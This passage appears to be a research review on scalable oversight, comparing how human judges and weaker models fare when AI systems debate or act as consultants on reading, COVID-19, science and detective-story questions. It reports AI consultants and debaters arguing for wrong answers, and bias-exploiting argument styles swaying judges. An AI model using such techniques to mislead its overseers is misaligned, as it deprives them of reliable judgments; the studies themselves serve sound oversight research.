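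*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports a similar limit for people who checked whether statements were factually correct. AI assistance made them more accurate, but no more accurate than the AI rater. The researchers got better accuracy than either by using the AI's rating where it was confident and an assisted person's rating elsewhere, although they had no separate data for choosing the confidence cut-off.

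### Why measures can rank pools differently

The amount that judges already know also affects comparisons between pools. In an invented example, experts get 65% on a set of questions. A pool of PhDs from other fields rises from 34% to 50% with a protocol's help, and a pool of laypeople rises from 25% to 45%. The laypeople gain more, at 20 points against 16. But the PhDs recover slightly more of the gap:

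$$\frac{50-34}{65-34} \approx 52\%, \qquad \frac{45-25}{65-25} = 50\%.$$

The PhDs also end up more accurate, so a researcher could report that the protocol works better for either pool, depending on the measure. The difference in the gap recovered is also fragile, since it would have reversed if the PhDs had scored 49% instead of 50%.

The measures can disagree even when the two pools behave the same way. Suppose everyone answers what they know and defers on the rest to a model that scores 50%. The laypeople know none of the answers, so their score rises from 25% with guessing to 50% with deferring. The PhDs know 12% of the answers, so their score rises from 34% to 56%.

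| Measure | Laypeople | PhDs |
|---|---|---|
| Gain over working alone | 25 points | 22 points |
| Gap recovered | 63% | 71% |
| Gain over the model alone | 0 points | 6 points |

Neither pool has evaluated any arguments, and the PhDs' six-point lead over the model comes entirely from what they knew beforehand. Yet the PhDs look worse at using the protocol by the first measure and better by the other two.

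### Questions that few people could answer

Recchia and colleagues tried to remove this advantage by choosing subjects that most people know little about. Their preliminary experiment gave 192 Prolific participants four two-option questions each, one on contract law, one on evidence law, one on medicine and one on Lojban, an invented language. The researchers selected the questions so that GPT-3.5 would get exactly three of each person's four right, and told participants that the model was usually but not always correct.

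Before talking to the model, participants were right 55% of the time, slightly better than guessing. By the formula, they knew about 10% of the answers, and the shortcut would have given them 77.5%. Those who just chatted with the model scored 69%, significantly less than the 75% they would have got by accepting its original answer every time. Another group, who first read arguments the model had written for both options, scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's 75%.

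Participants across both groups correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong. In 20 of those cases, the model switched to supporting the correct answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants noticed contradictions in what it said, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. Only one person reported already knowing the answer. This is evidence that ordinary people can sometimes detect a model's mistake on an unfamiliar subject.

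However, participants also ended up wrong or undecided on about 100 of the 576 questions that the model had got right. They departed from its answer about twice as often when it was wrong (38%) as when it was right (18%), which was too small a difference to improve on the model's accuracy. The model was right three times as often as it was wrong, so participants had to be three times as likely to depart from a wrong answer as from a right one just to break even. Twice as likely would be enough to help if right and wrong answers were equally common, but with a model that is right 95% of the time, they would have to be 19 times as likely to break even.

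The experiment also provides a little direct evidence on which traits might predict good judging. Accuracy correlated with numeracy (0.25) and with scores on a logical deduction test (0.15), but not significantly with scores on a cognitive reflection test. Numeracy was no longer a significant predictor once the researchers accounted for other factors. But each person answered only four questions, far too few to tell a good judge from a lucky one, so the true correlations could be considerably larger.

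### Twenty minutes of research

The Prolific participants spent about seven minutes on each question and were not allowed to look anything up. For their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 people in the UK through Upwork, a freelance marketplace. All had already completed a short version of the task. Each answered 48 questions over several weeks, on the same two areas of law, surgery and Lojban, for $17.50 a question.

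The freelancers gave an initial probability for each option and then read an answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time. They revised their estimates, researched the question online for about 20 minutes without AI, and gave a final probability. Half of them received six suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up. For a Lojban translation, for instance, it suggested checking the exact meaning of the verb in each option.

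The suggestions made no significant difference. Freelancers who received them were right 73% of the time, and the others 74%. The scores varied so little within each group that a benefit of more than about two points is unlikely. The suggestions may not have been good enough to help. Experts reviewed the suggestions for the 12 questions that GPT-4 had got wrong and judged only 39% of those suggestions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

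Neither group did better than it would have by always agreeing with GPT-4. Recchia and colleagues wrote that they knew of no published test in which human judges did better with an oversight protocol than with open consultancy from a leading model. Ordinary consultancy avoids this problem, since blind agreement scores only 50%, but it doesn't show whether people can resist an adviser they have come to trust because it is usually right.

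Recchia and colleagues also asked ten people to research the same questions online without seeing an AI answer. They averaged 73%, so seeing GPT-4's answer brought no clear benefit. Their scores had a standard deviation of 12 points, compared with four to six in the main groups. Two of the ten got 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 freelancers. This group was small and the researchers did not assign people to it at random, but the contrast suggests that seeing GPT-4's answer first pulled most people towards the same verdicts. It may have held back the strongest participants as well as helping the weakest.

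### More confident in wrong answers

The freelancers became more confident in GPT-4's answer after reading it, and more confident again after their research. Their confidence rose even when the answer was wrong, though by less. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict the answer. One, who had become more confident in a wrong answer, reported finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

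That reasoning can be sound in a single case. Suppose a search exposes 40% of wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. Someone who starts out 75% confident and finds no contradiction should become more confident:

$$\frac{0.75}{0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.6} \approx 83\%.$$

But confidence should drop to zero in the 40% of cases where the search exposes a wrong answer. Average confidence in wrong answers should therefore fall from 75% to 50%, even though it rises in most cases. More generally, if people weigh the evidence correctly, research should on average reduce their confidence in false answers.

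The freelancers' average confidence in wrong answers went up, so they were probably giving too much weight to evidence that agreed with GPT-4, which Recchia and colleagues call confirmation bias. However, there were only 12 wrong answers, and for some of those questions the easiest information to find may really be misleading. In the second part of the study, the researchers offered $15 for each correct answer, and confidence in wrong answers still rose.

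### Experience in the field

The researchers also asked whether participants had worked or trained in medicine or law, or had ever learned a constructed language. None of these predicted how much probability people gave to the correct answers. This is weak evidence that a judge's knowledge of the field doesn't matter, because so few participants had these backgrounds that the study could hardly have detected an effect. Of the 116 participants, including the group without AI, 16 had medical experience, ten had legal experience and three had learned a constructed language.

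The analysis was also poorly suited to detecting the benefit, because it estimated a single effect of medical experience across all 48 questions, and only 12 were about surgery. If doctors were 20 points more accurate on surgery and no better on law or Lojban, their overall advantage would be five points. A fairer test would compare doctors with other people on the surgery questions alone.

The study also does not show how PhDs compare with the general public. At least 88 of the 116 participants had a university degree, but only six had a doctorate. Recchia and colleagues did not report results for those six separately, and six would be too few for a useful comparison anyway.

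The final probability people gave to the correct answer depended much more on the question than on the person. After allowing for the other factors in the analysis, the standard deviation was 0.85 between questions and 0.29 between people, measured in log-odds, a scale that stretches out probabilities near 0% and 100%. An average person gave the correct answer to an average question a final probability of about 77%. Someone one standard deviation better would have given it 82%. The average person would have given it 89% if the question had been one standard deviation easier, and 59% if it had been one standard deviation harder.

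Two studies that use different questions could therefore get very different results from the same pool of judges. But these figures probably understate how much judges can differ, because everyone in the analysis had passed the same trial and seen the same answer from GPT-4, which was misleading on a quarter of the questions. This makes the judges look more alike and exaggerates the differences between questions. The choice of judge may matter more in a protocol that doesn't start by showing the judge an answer from a usually reliable model.

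## Does debate work equally well for crowdworkers, paid annotators and trained debaters?

Nobody has tested these groups in the same experiment. In separate studies, debates did not help crowdworkers or carefully chosen freelancers, but experienced debaters judged 84% of debates correctly and trained annotators 88%. Differences between the judges may explain little of that contrast, because the crowdworkers and freelancers could look at the text under discussion while the other two groups could not, and the researchers did not all compare debate with the same alternative.

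All of these studies used questions from the same dataset, QuALITY, which makes them easier to compare than most.

### How QuALITY makes a blinded judge

In *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) aimed to collect questions that readers cannot answer by skimming. They hired 22 writers, most with degrees or work experience in literature or teaching, to read long texts and write four-option questions about them. The dataset has 6,737 questions on 381 texts. Three quarters of the texts come from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books, and most of these are science fiction stories.

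Five people then tried each question with only 40 seconds to look at the text. Another three or five people read the whole text first and had no time limit. Pang and colleagues labelled a question "hard" if most of the hurried readers got it wrong, which was true of half the questions. Three new readers later voted on a sample of questions, again without a time limit, and their vote matched the answer key on 89.1% of the hard ones.

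To turn a question into a debate, researchers keep the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and let only the debaters read the story. In one example, which a judge can follow without having read the story, an alien ship has trapped some passengers, and the question is what the ship mainly cares about. The correct answer is delivering them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. One debater argues that the masters must be bounty hunters, since they want captives in good condition. The other replies that the story never mentions bounty hunters and quotes a line in which the ship explains that its masters want to examine the passengers.

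In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge started with little idea of the answer, giving an opening estimate between 45% and 55%. The answer options can still contain clues. In Khan and colleagues' study, people who saw only the question and the two answers chose correctly 60% of the time.

### Crowdworkers and freelancers who could see the story

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, recruited 194 Mechanical Turk workers who had good records on earlier jobs and had passed a short reading test. Fourteen experienced writers hired through Upwork wrote arguments of up to 500 characters for the answers they were given, and supported each argument with one to three quotations. The writers did not see or answer each other's arguments.

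These judges were only partly blinded, because they could look at the whole story for 90 seconds. They could click on a quotation to go to its place in the text. They earned 15 cents per question plus 40 cents for each correct answer, and found out immediately whether they were right.

On about half the questions, workers who had only the story were right 68.0% of the time. Adding the quotations raised this to 73.3%, but accuracy was 71.7% when workers also had the arguments. The other questions showed the same pattern. In the released data, three workers judged each of 1,472 questions in each condition, so the experiment would probably have detected a benefit from the arguments of more than two or three percentage points.

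Some workers were consistently better than others. Their accuracy with the story alone correlated at 0.43 with their accuracy when they also had quotations and arguments. Being a good judge here may therefore have depended partly on skill at searching a text. In a survey of 91 workers, 21 said they had stopped reading the arguments or never started, because they found them misleading. These 21 were no less accurate than the others.

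Later that year, the team added a round of rebuttals and chose its judges more carefully in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). From 144 freelancers who applied through Upwork, the researchers hired 32, preferring teachers, writers and lawyers to programmers and doctors, and kept the 16 who did best in a pilot. These judges again had access to the story. They had up to five minutes for each judgment and could abstain.

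After reading the arguments and rebuttals, the judges answered 72.2% of questions correctly and 20.7% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. With quotations but no arguments, they answered 74.8% correctly and 17.5% incorrectly. When Parrish and colleagues changed the bonuses to make abstaining more attractive, the judges answered 64.7% correctly with arguments and 66.7% without. None of the differences between debate and no debate was statistically significant. With only 16 judges, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but there was no sign that better judges and a second turn made the arguments useful.

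### Experienced debaters who could not

Michael and colleagues had 19 people take turns debating and judging. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, with at least a year of competitive experience. Six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal reasoning for six years. The researchers paid them by the hour, ranked them on a leaderboard and told them the correct answer after each debate. They also met regularly to discuss debates that had gone wrong.

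The judges saw only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. They could question the debaters and decide when to stop. The team ran both debate and consultancy, first with people arguing and then also with GPT-4.

| Who argued | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% of 154 | 74% of 96 |
| GPT-4 | 78% of 87 | 80% of 76 |

When people argued, debate did ten points better than consultancy, but the samples were small, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 20 points. The comparison was also imperfect because debates began in February 2023 and consultancies only in June, and some participants changed in between. After allowing for differences between judges, Michael and colleagues still found a barely significant difference (p = 0.0487).

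Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0, and judges' confidence matched their accuracy better. The quotations in an average debate covered only 3.5% of the story, so the judges did not succeed by piecing the whole text together.

GPT-4 was a worse debater than the students. More than a third of the text it quoted in debates had already been quoted, compared with 3% for people. When GPT-4 consultants argued for the wrong answer, they fooled judges 13% of the time, compared with 40% for human consultants. Debate had no detectable advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 argued, even though the judges came from the same pool as in the human experiments. This suggests that experienced judges are not enough to make debate work better than consultancy, although the samples are too small to establish that the benefit of debate differed between human and AI debaters.

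### Trained annotators

Khan and colleagues recruited 30 people through Pareto, a company that finds annotators by referral, and paid them $35 an hour. All spoke fluent English, and Pareto had vetted them for general reasoning skills. They spent a week practising on 24 easier questions with the answers revealed afterwards, then a week on 24 hard questions without feedback. The researchers kept 21 of them, dropping people who often disagreed with the others or explained their verdicts poorly. They made this choice without the answer key, since a team supervising a very capable AI system would not have one. When they checked the answers later, ranking the annotators by agreement gave much the same order as ranking them by accuracy.

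The 21 judges then played a game that trains people to report their confidence accurately, and took part in seven trial experiments. By the main experiment, they had judged an average of more than 100 further debates and consultancies each, so they were no longer much like new members of an online panel.

In the main experiment, copies of GPT-4-Turbo argued for three rounds. Before each turn, the software generated 16 possible arguments and used the one that another copy of the model rated most persuasive. The annotators were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. If a person who has read the story would score 92.5%, as Michael and colleagues estimate for similar questions, then debate recovered

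$$\frac{88-60}{92.5-60} \approx 86\%$$

of the gap and consultancy about 55%. The 60% for unaided judges comes from a separate set of just 24 questions, so it could be several points off. Even if it were really 50% or 70%, debate would have recovered at least 80% of the gap.

Combining the verdicts of up to six annotators raised accuracy in debates to between 95% and 98%. Each annotator judged a different debate on the same question, so the improvement could come from cancelling out the judges' mistakes or the debaters'.

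### How much judges differ within a pool

In Michael and colleagues' study, the best two judges were right in all 36 human debates they judged between them, and everyone in the top half was right at least 90% of the time. Luck could produce much of this pattern, so it doesn't show that debate works almost perfectly with the right judges.

Suppose the 19 participants had shared the 154 debates equally, with about eight each, and that every one of them had the same 84% chance of being right. The chance of a perfect record would be

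$$0.84^8 \approx 0.25,$$

so four or five of them would have one. The top half would average about 94%, despite being no better than the rest. Luck is a less convincing explanation for the best two judges, because 36 debates is more than double an equal share for two people. If they judged 18 each, an ordinary judge would have had only a 4% chance of matching either record.

Michael and colleagues also fitted a statistical model meant to separate skill from luck. The next table converts its estimates into accuracy for an average judge and judges one standard deviation below and above average.

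| Protocol | Weaker judge | Average judge | Stronger judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 80% | 86% | 90% |
| Consultancy with a person | 60% | 75% | 86% |
| Debate between copies of GPT-4 | 60% | 79% | 90% |
| Consultancy with GPT-4 | 52% | 86% | 97% |

If the judges who do worse with a human consultant are also the ones who do worse with a human debate, switching from consultant to debate gains a weaker judge 20 points and a stronger judge only four. Debate could therefore look barely worthwhile in a study with a few excellent judges and very valuable in one with weaker judges.

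The estimates are rough, and the model's form rules out a larger spread in human debates than in the other three protocols. But Khan and colleagues also found that their 21 annotators differed less in debate than in consultancy. Most of the spread in consultancy came from cases where the adviser argued for the wrong answer, because some annotators were much better than others at detecting this.

Researchers who want a strong pool of judges should select them on one set of debates and measure their accuracy on another, as Parrish and colleagues did with their pilot. Reporting the top half's accuracy on the same debates used to select them would overstate their ability. Similarly, scoring GPQA's non-experts on questions selected because non-experts got them wrong would understate their ability.

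### What changed along with the judges

| | Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 194 crowdworkers | 16 freelancers | 19 students and researchers, mostly experienced debaters | 21 trained annotators |
| Access to the story | 90 seconds | Up to 5 minutes per judgment | None | None |
| Debaters | Hired writers | Hired writers | The same 19 people, or GPT-4 | GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 arguments |
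| Length | One argument each | Argument and rebuttal | Until the judge stopped | Three rounds |
| Quotations | Linked to the story | Linked to the story | Verified | Verified |
| Questions from the judge | No | No | Yes | In half the protocols |
| Feedback on answers | After every question | After every question | After every debate | Only in initial training |
| Pay | Mostly for correct answers | Bonuses for accuracy and suitable confidence | Hourly, with a leaderboard | Hourly |
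| Comparison | Quotations without arguments | Quotations without arguments | Consultancy | Consultancy, or no help |
| Benefit of debate | None | None | 10 points | 10 points, or 28 |

Almost everything changed between the studies, so we can't tell whether the judges caused the improvement. Verified quotations probably don't explain it, since judges in all four studies could trust that the quotations were real. Feedback doesn't fit the pattern either, because the annotators did well without it and the crowdworkers got it after every question.

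Michael and colleagues offer three possible reasons why debate helped their judges but not the earlier ones: the debates could go on longer, the judges could ask questions, and the judges could not see the story. Later results count against the first two. Khan and colleagues found that annotators who could question the debaters were no more accurate than those who read a finished transcript. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that a model judge was equally accurate after one-turn and two-turn debates. But people may make better use of extra turns than models do. Michael and colleagues' judges had stopped after a single round in a quarter of the human debates they got wrong.

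Access to the story is a more promising explanation. A judge who can search the text has another way to find the answer and may pay little attention to the arguments. Access also raises the score that debate has to beat. Leaving out abstentions, the freelancers were right 81% of the time without any arguments, close to the experienced debaters' 84% with a full debate.

The studies also differed in what they tested. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments add anything to well-chosen quotations. Neither of the later teams tested this on people, but Khan and colleagues tested it with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, and it was more accurate with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments. The crowdworkers had also tended to be more accurate with quotations alone. Of the 16 annotators who replied to a survey by Khan and colleagues, 13 said they relied mostly on quotations.

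The positive and negative results may therefore be compatible. Debate could help mainly because two opponents pick out the lines that matter. If so, a judge who already has those lines gains little from the debaters' arguments, and crowdworkers might do well judging a debate about a story they could not see, but nobody has tried this with them.

The closest we have to a direct comparison of the pools is Khan and colleagues' first trial experiment. The debaters were the same version of GPT-4 that Michael and colleagues had used, without the step that picked the best of several arguments. The annotators were right in at least 86% of the debates they read as finished transcripts, compared with 78% for the New York judges. Debate also beat consultancy in this trial, which it had not done in New York with the same model. The prompts and questions differed, and the 78% has a margin of error of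 about plus or minus nine points, so the annotators may not have been better. But the comparison gives no reason to think that judges need experience of competitive debating.

A better-controlled test would be fairly easy to run. Michael and colleagues have released their debates, so a researcher could show the same transcripts to crowdworkers, annotators and debaters who have not read the stories. Any difference in accuracy would come from the judges.

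### What a blinded judge cannot show

Hiding a story from judges is a good way to test whether they can weigh evidence that someone else has selected. It also keeps them from relying on what they already know, as Bowman and colleagues' participants may have done on MMLU.

But a blinded judge lacks only facts. Once a debater quotes the line about examining the passengers, the judge can see that it counts against the bounty hunters. A debater in organic chemistry might quote a textbook to show that a reaction inverts the arrangement of atoms around a carbon atom. This could refute the opponent completely, and a layperson might not notice. Verifying the quotation wouldn't help a layperson who doesn't see what follows from it.

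Khan and colleagues found this difference when they used language models as judges. GPT-4 debaters helped judges that could not see the story, but they did not help Claude 2, a weaker model, with MMLU questions, where the judge had the same information as the debaters. The researchers suspected that Claude 2 was too poor at weighing arguments. Both models date from 2023, so the result is weak evidence about current models, but it shows that debate can help a judge that lacks information without helping one that is less capable.

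Science debates can also fail in a way that story debates rarely do. In experiments on tricky physics questions that Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported in 2020, a dishonest debater could build a long argument that both sides knew was wrong, but neither could confidently identify the faulty step. Michael and colleagues did not find this to be a significant problem with stories, where a debater can often expose a false claim by quoting a line or two.

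Blinded judges also start with no strong opinion. A layperson judging a physics question may start with a firm but mistaken intuition, which a dishonest debater can exploit. Even in the story debates, false intuitions contributed to 29% of the wrong verdicts when the debaters were human.

The results could also underestimate debate. Anyone can understand a line from a science fiction story without much explanation, but a layperson may need someone to explain what a line from a chemistry textbook means and why it matters. Parrish and colleagues therefore leave open the possibility that debate helps with highly technical questions, even though it did not help their judges with stories.

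## Does debate help ordinary people judge unfamiliar claims, and can weaker models replace them?

In two recent studies, debates between AI models made online participants more accurate, by about 7 percentage points on claims about COVID-19 and 16 points on little-known scientific developments. In a third study, people who judged debates about detective stories did no better than guessing, and changing the style of one side's arguments won that side more votes. Weaker language models are not yet reliable substitutes for these judges. Some match people's average accuracy, but they get different questions wrong and often don't become more accurate with debates that help people.

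### Two pools with opposite beliefs about COVID-19

People often have an opinion about a question before any debate begins. To find out whether such opinions interfere with their judgment, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited judges who disagreed about COVID-19. They surveyed 650 Americans through Prolific and kept 68 after several rounds of filtering. Half accepted the scientific consensus, and the other half believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work.

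The judges marked each factual claim (for example, that surgical masks block aerosols better than homemade cloth masks) true or false, heard from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and answered again. In one protocol, two copies of the model debated for three rounds, and in the other, a single copy acted as consultant. The judges could ask questions in both. The models could cite both reliable sources and misinformation, and the judges could not look at either. The study collected 448 sessions of each protocol.

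| Judges | Protocol | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Sceptical | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | Consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by seven points in both pools. Rahman and colleagues emphasise debate's advantage over consultancy, which was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptical ones. The pools differed mainly in how they responded to consultancy. When the consultant argued for the wrong answer, mainstream judges ended up right 29% of the time and sceptical judges 47%. When it argued for the right answer, the figures were 86% and 82%. Perhaps people who distrust official advice are also harder to mislead with an AI's advice. But each pool had only 34 people, and a test of whether belief changed debate's advantage over consultancy was inconclusive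 (p = 0.13).

The comparison between protocols is also uneven, because the debate judges had more practice and were more carefully selected. All 68 judges did consultancy first, and Rahman and colleagues then picked 51 of them for debate, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. This may explain part of debate's ten-point lead in final accuracy. The seven-point gain is safer evidence because it comes from comparing the same people's answers before and after debate, although those 51 people were picked from 650.

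Debate also improved calibration. On a version of the Brier score that gives 0.25 for always stating 50% confidence, judges improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy.

Before they got any help, the two pools were about equally accurate. A person's opinion of vaccines does little to predict whether they know that men often have higher antibody levels than women after exposure to the virus.

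### Starting below chance

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues tested beliefs that bear more directly on the question. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments, including nuclear fusion, supersonic aircraft and mirror-image versions of biological molecules. Each pair had a true statement and a false one that fitted a broader misconception. For instance, someone who thinks no reliable supersonic aircraft has ever existed will probably reject the true statement that the US banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. No outside experts checked the statements.

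Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people through Prolific and kept 507 responses, after excluding people who rushed or failed an attention check. The participants spoke English as their first language and had a 95% approval rate on earlier jobs. The researchers told them not to look anything up. The debaters were two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of at most 100 words. Each participant saw only one debate or consultancy, so nobody could improve with practice.

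Participants first said whether they held the broader misconception. Where one group was clearly larger, the researchers randomly removed some of its members, so that roughly half the judges would start with the wrong idea. The main debate group had 47 people with the true belief, who were right about the specific statements 61.7% of the time before the debate, and 45 with the misconception, who were right 20.0% of the time. The starting score was therefore

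$$\frac{47 \times 61.7\% + 45 \times 20.0\%}{92} \approx 41.3\%.$$

This group started below 50% because the misconception led people to the false statement. If everyone had held the true belief, the starting score would have been about 62%.

After the debate, accuracy rose to 70.2% among people with the true belief and 44.4% among those with the misconception, and overall accuracy was 57.6%. In a separate consultancy group of 80 people, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57% to 73%.

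Starting so low gave debate more room to help. Let *s* be the share of judges who are right at the start, *c* the chance that a debate corrects a judge who is wrong, and *h* the chance that it misleads a judge who is right. Then

$$\text{gain} = (1-s)\,c - s\,h.$$

In the main debate group, 19 of the 54 people who started out wrong changed to the right answer (*c* ≈ 0.35), and 4 of the 38 who started out right changed to the wrong one (*h* ≈ 0.11). Since 41% started out right (*s*), these rates produce the observed gain of 16 points. If *s* were 64%, as it was for the mainstream COVID-19 judges, the same rates would produce a gain of six points, close to the seven that Rahman and colleagues found. The two studies may have measured much the same effect, even though one gain is more than twice the other.

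If *s* were 77%, the gain would be zero, and a pool that started above that would lose accuracy. A researcher who gave this protocol to well-informed judges could easily conclude that debate doesn't work. The rates might also change, since people who know more about a subject may be harder to mislead.

The 16-point gain is probably too high as a general estimate. Two other groups read debates before discussing them with other judges. With those groups included, accuracy across all 324 people rose from 48% to 59%. In the main group alone, the final score of 57.6% has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so it could be the result of guessing. Its nine-point lead over the final consultancy score has a margin of error of about 15 points.

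The direction in which people changed their answers is better evidence for debate. People in the consultancy group switched often, but 18 went from right to wrong and 16 from wrong to right. In the main debate group, almost five times as many answers changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, so they may have learned something about the topic in general, but the result could also be due to chance.

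### Adding up votes

Carro and colleagues also calculated how groups of three would have voted. They sorted 216 people into 72 groups whose members had read the same debate. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, or two more correct groups each time. Accuracy rose 19.4 points with both methods, so weighting by confidence did not increase the benefit of debate.

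Individually, these 216 people improved by only 13 points, because 43 of them changed to the right answer and 15 to the wrong one. The larger gain for groups comes from the arithmetic of voting. If each of three judges is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the majority is right with probability

$$p^2(3-2p).$$

Majority voting moves accuracy further from 50%, in whichever direction the individual judges already lean. If individual accuracy rose from 45.4% to 58.4%, the formula would take majority accuracy from 43.1% to 62.4%, which is almost exactly what happened. The judges were not really identical or independent, as the formula assumes, but we can explain the result without supposing that groups got more out of the debates than individuals did.

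Group discussion did not improve accuracy. After reading a debate, 127 participants discussed it in chat groups for three to ten minutes, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

### Winning votes through style

Judges may respond to how an argument is presented, even though debate is supposed to reward true arguments. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, recruited 400 fluent English speakers with a 100% approval rate on Prolific. They excluded 31 for reading implausibly fast or failing a question about the story. Each of the remaining 369 judged one debate about a detective story they had not read. One language model accused the culprit, and another accused an innocent suspect whom many earlier readers had thought guilty. Participants earned $4.50, plus 50 cents for choosing correctly.

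In most of the debates, Liu and colleagues had rewritten one side's arguments in a style meant to exploit a common bias, such as the tendency to trust longer or more technical arguments. This shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 points, with a 95% interval of 2.9 to 14.2. The estimated effects of the four styles ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant by itself. These effects may be larger than such styles usually have, because the researchers kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six language models.

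The researchers rewrote the true side as often as the false one, so the change in style could not affect overall accuracy much. Participants were right just over 51% of the time, both in the rewritten debates and in the 72 verdicts on unaltered ones. Nobody judged the cases without a debate, so we can't calculate how much debate improved accuracy. Still, the participants did far worse than the annotators and experienced debaters who judged debates about QuALITY stories. The participants could not question the debaters, and the detective stories were puzzles designed to mislead the reader.

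Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side, which accused the culprit, spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this to speaking order, but they used only four stories and never changed the order within a story. The true side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two. The result would look the same if the two stories in which it spoke first were easier.

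Judges also rated their experience of judging debates and of taking part in them, and their familiarity with detective stories and with the bias in question. None of these was associated with higher accuracy, and none reliably protected judges against the rewritten arguments. Judges very familiar with detective stories were right less often than those who knew little about them (42% against 58%, p = 0.048), but one such result could easily occur by chance when several measures are tested.

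However, one verdict per person is a very rough measure of ability. Suppose that judges' true accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points and that expertise has a correlation of 0.3 with it. A single verdict, scored as right or wrong, has a standard deviation of about 50 points, so expertise would have a correlation with it of only

$$0.3 \times \frac{10}{50} = 0.06.$$

A study would need about 2,200 judges to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect, so one with 369 could miss it even if expertise is a useful predictor.

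### Same average, different mistakes

Many researchers use a weaker model instead of a person as the judge, a set-up sometimes called artificial sandwiching. Kenton and colleagues made about five million calls to language models across nine tasks, far more than any study could run with people. Model judges are good for testing protocols quickly, but the results are useful for human oversight only if models respond to a protocol roughly as people do.

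At first sight, the COVID-19 study is encouraging. GPT-4o judged the debates with 69.8% accuracy, almost the same as people's 70.1%. But Rahman and colleagues also checked how often GPT-4o and a person reached the same verdict on the same claim, and they agreed only 67.9% of the time. Two judges who are each right 70% of the time and make unrelated mistakes would agree about 58% of the time:

$$0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.58.$$

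The model's mistakes overlapped only loosely with people's. It would help to know how often two people agree on the same debate, since no substitute can be expected to agree with people more often than they agree with each other.

Rahman and colleagues then told GPT-4o to play individual participants, giving it their age, education, politics and views on COVID-19. Its accuracy rose to between 77% and 79%, higher than that of the people it was playing. Its agreement with them slipped to 66.1%, so the role-playing did not make it better at imitating human judges.

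The detective stories provide another comparison, because Liu and colleagues published the verdicts of the six models they used for screening. The table below shows accuracy across all versions of each debate. The figures for people cover the 242 participants whose written explanations the researchers analysed.

| Story | People | Six models |
|---|---|---|
| *Our Quarterback Is Missing* | 72% | 51% |
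| *The Diamond Necklace* | 66% | 34% |
| *The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy* | 51% | 71% |
| *The Missing Briefcase* | 29% | 56% |

Overall, the models were right 53% of the time, about the same as people, but people did better on the first two stories and the models on the other two. People sided with the first speaker in 61% of verdicts and the models in 40%. Four stories are too few to explain these differences, but a researcher who tested only the models would have been wrong about which debates mislead people.

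### Models that already know the answer

Carro and colleagues had several models judge the same kind of science debates. The next table shows how some of them did without instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People (main debate group) | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
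| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Among these models, only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Carro and colleagues conclude that the benefits of debate for people may not extend to weaker AI judges.

Much of the contrast between the larger models and the human judges may come from their starting scores. These models were less capable than the debaters but had probably read about these developments in training, so they were not really non-experts. If a judge started at 85% accuracy and had the same correction and error rates as the human debate group, debate would lower the judge's accuracy by almost four points, compared with the six points Claude Sonnet 4 lost. People who knew as much as these models might have done no better.

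That explanation doesn't work for Gemma-3-4B, a small model that anyone can download. Given its starting score, it would have gained two points at the human rates, but it lost 25 and ended up scoring close to chance. A model this weak may not be able to follow the arguments well enough to benefit from them.

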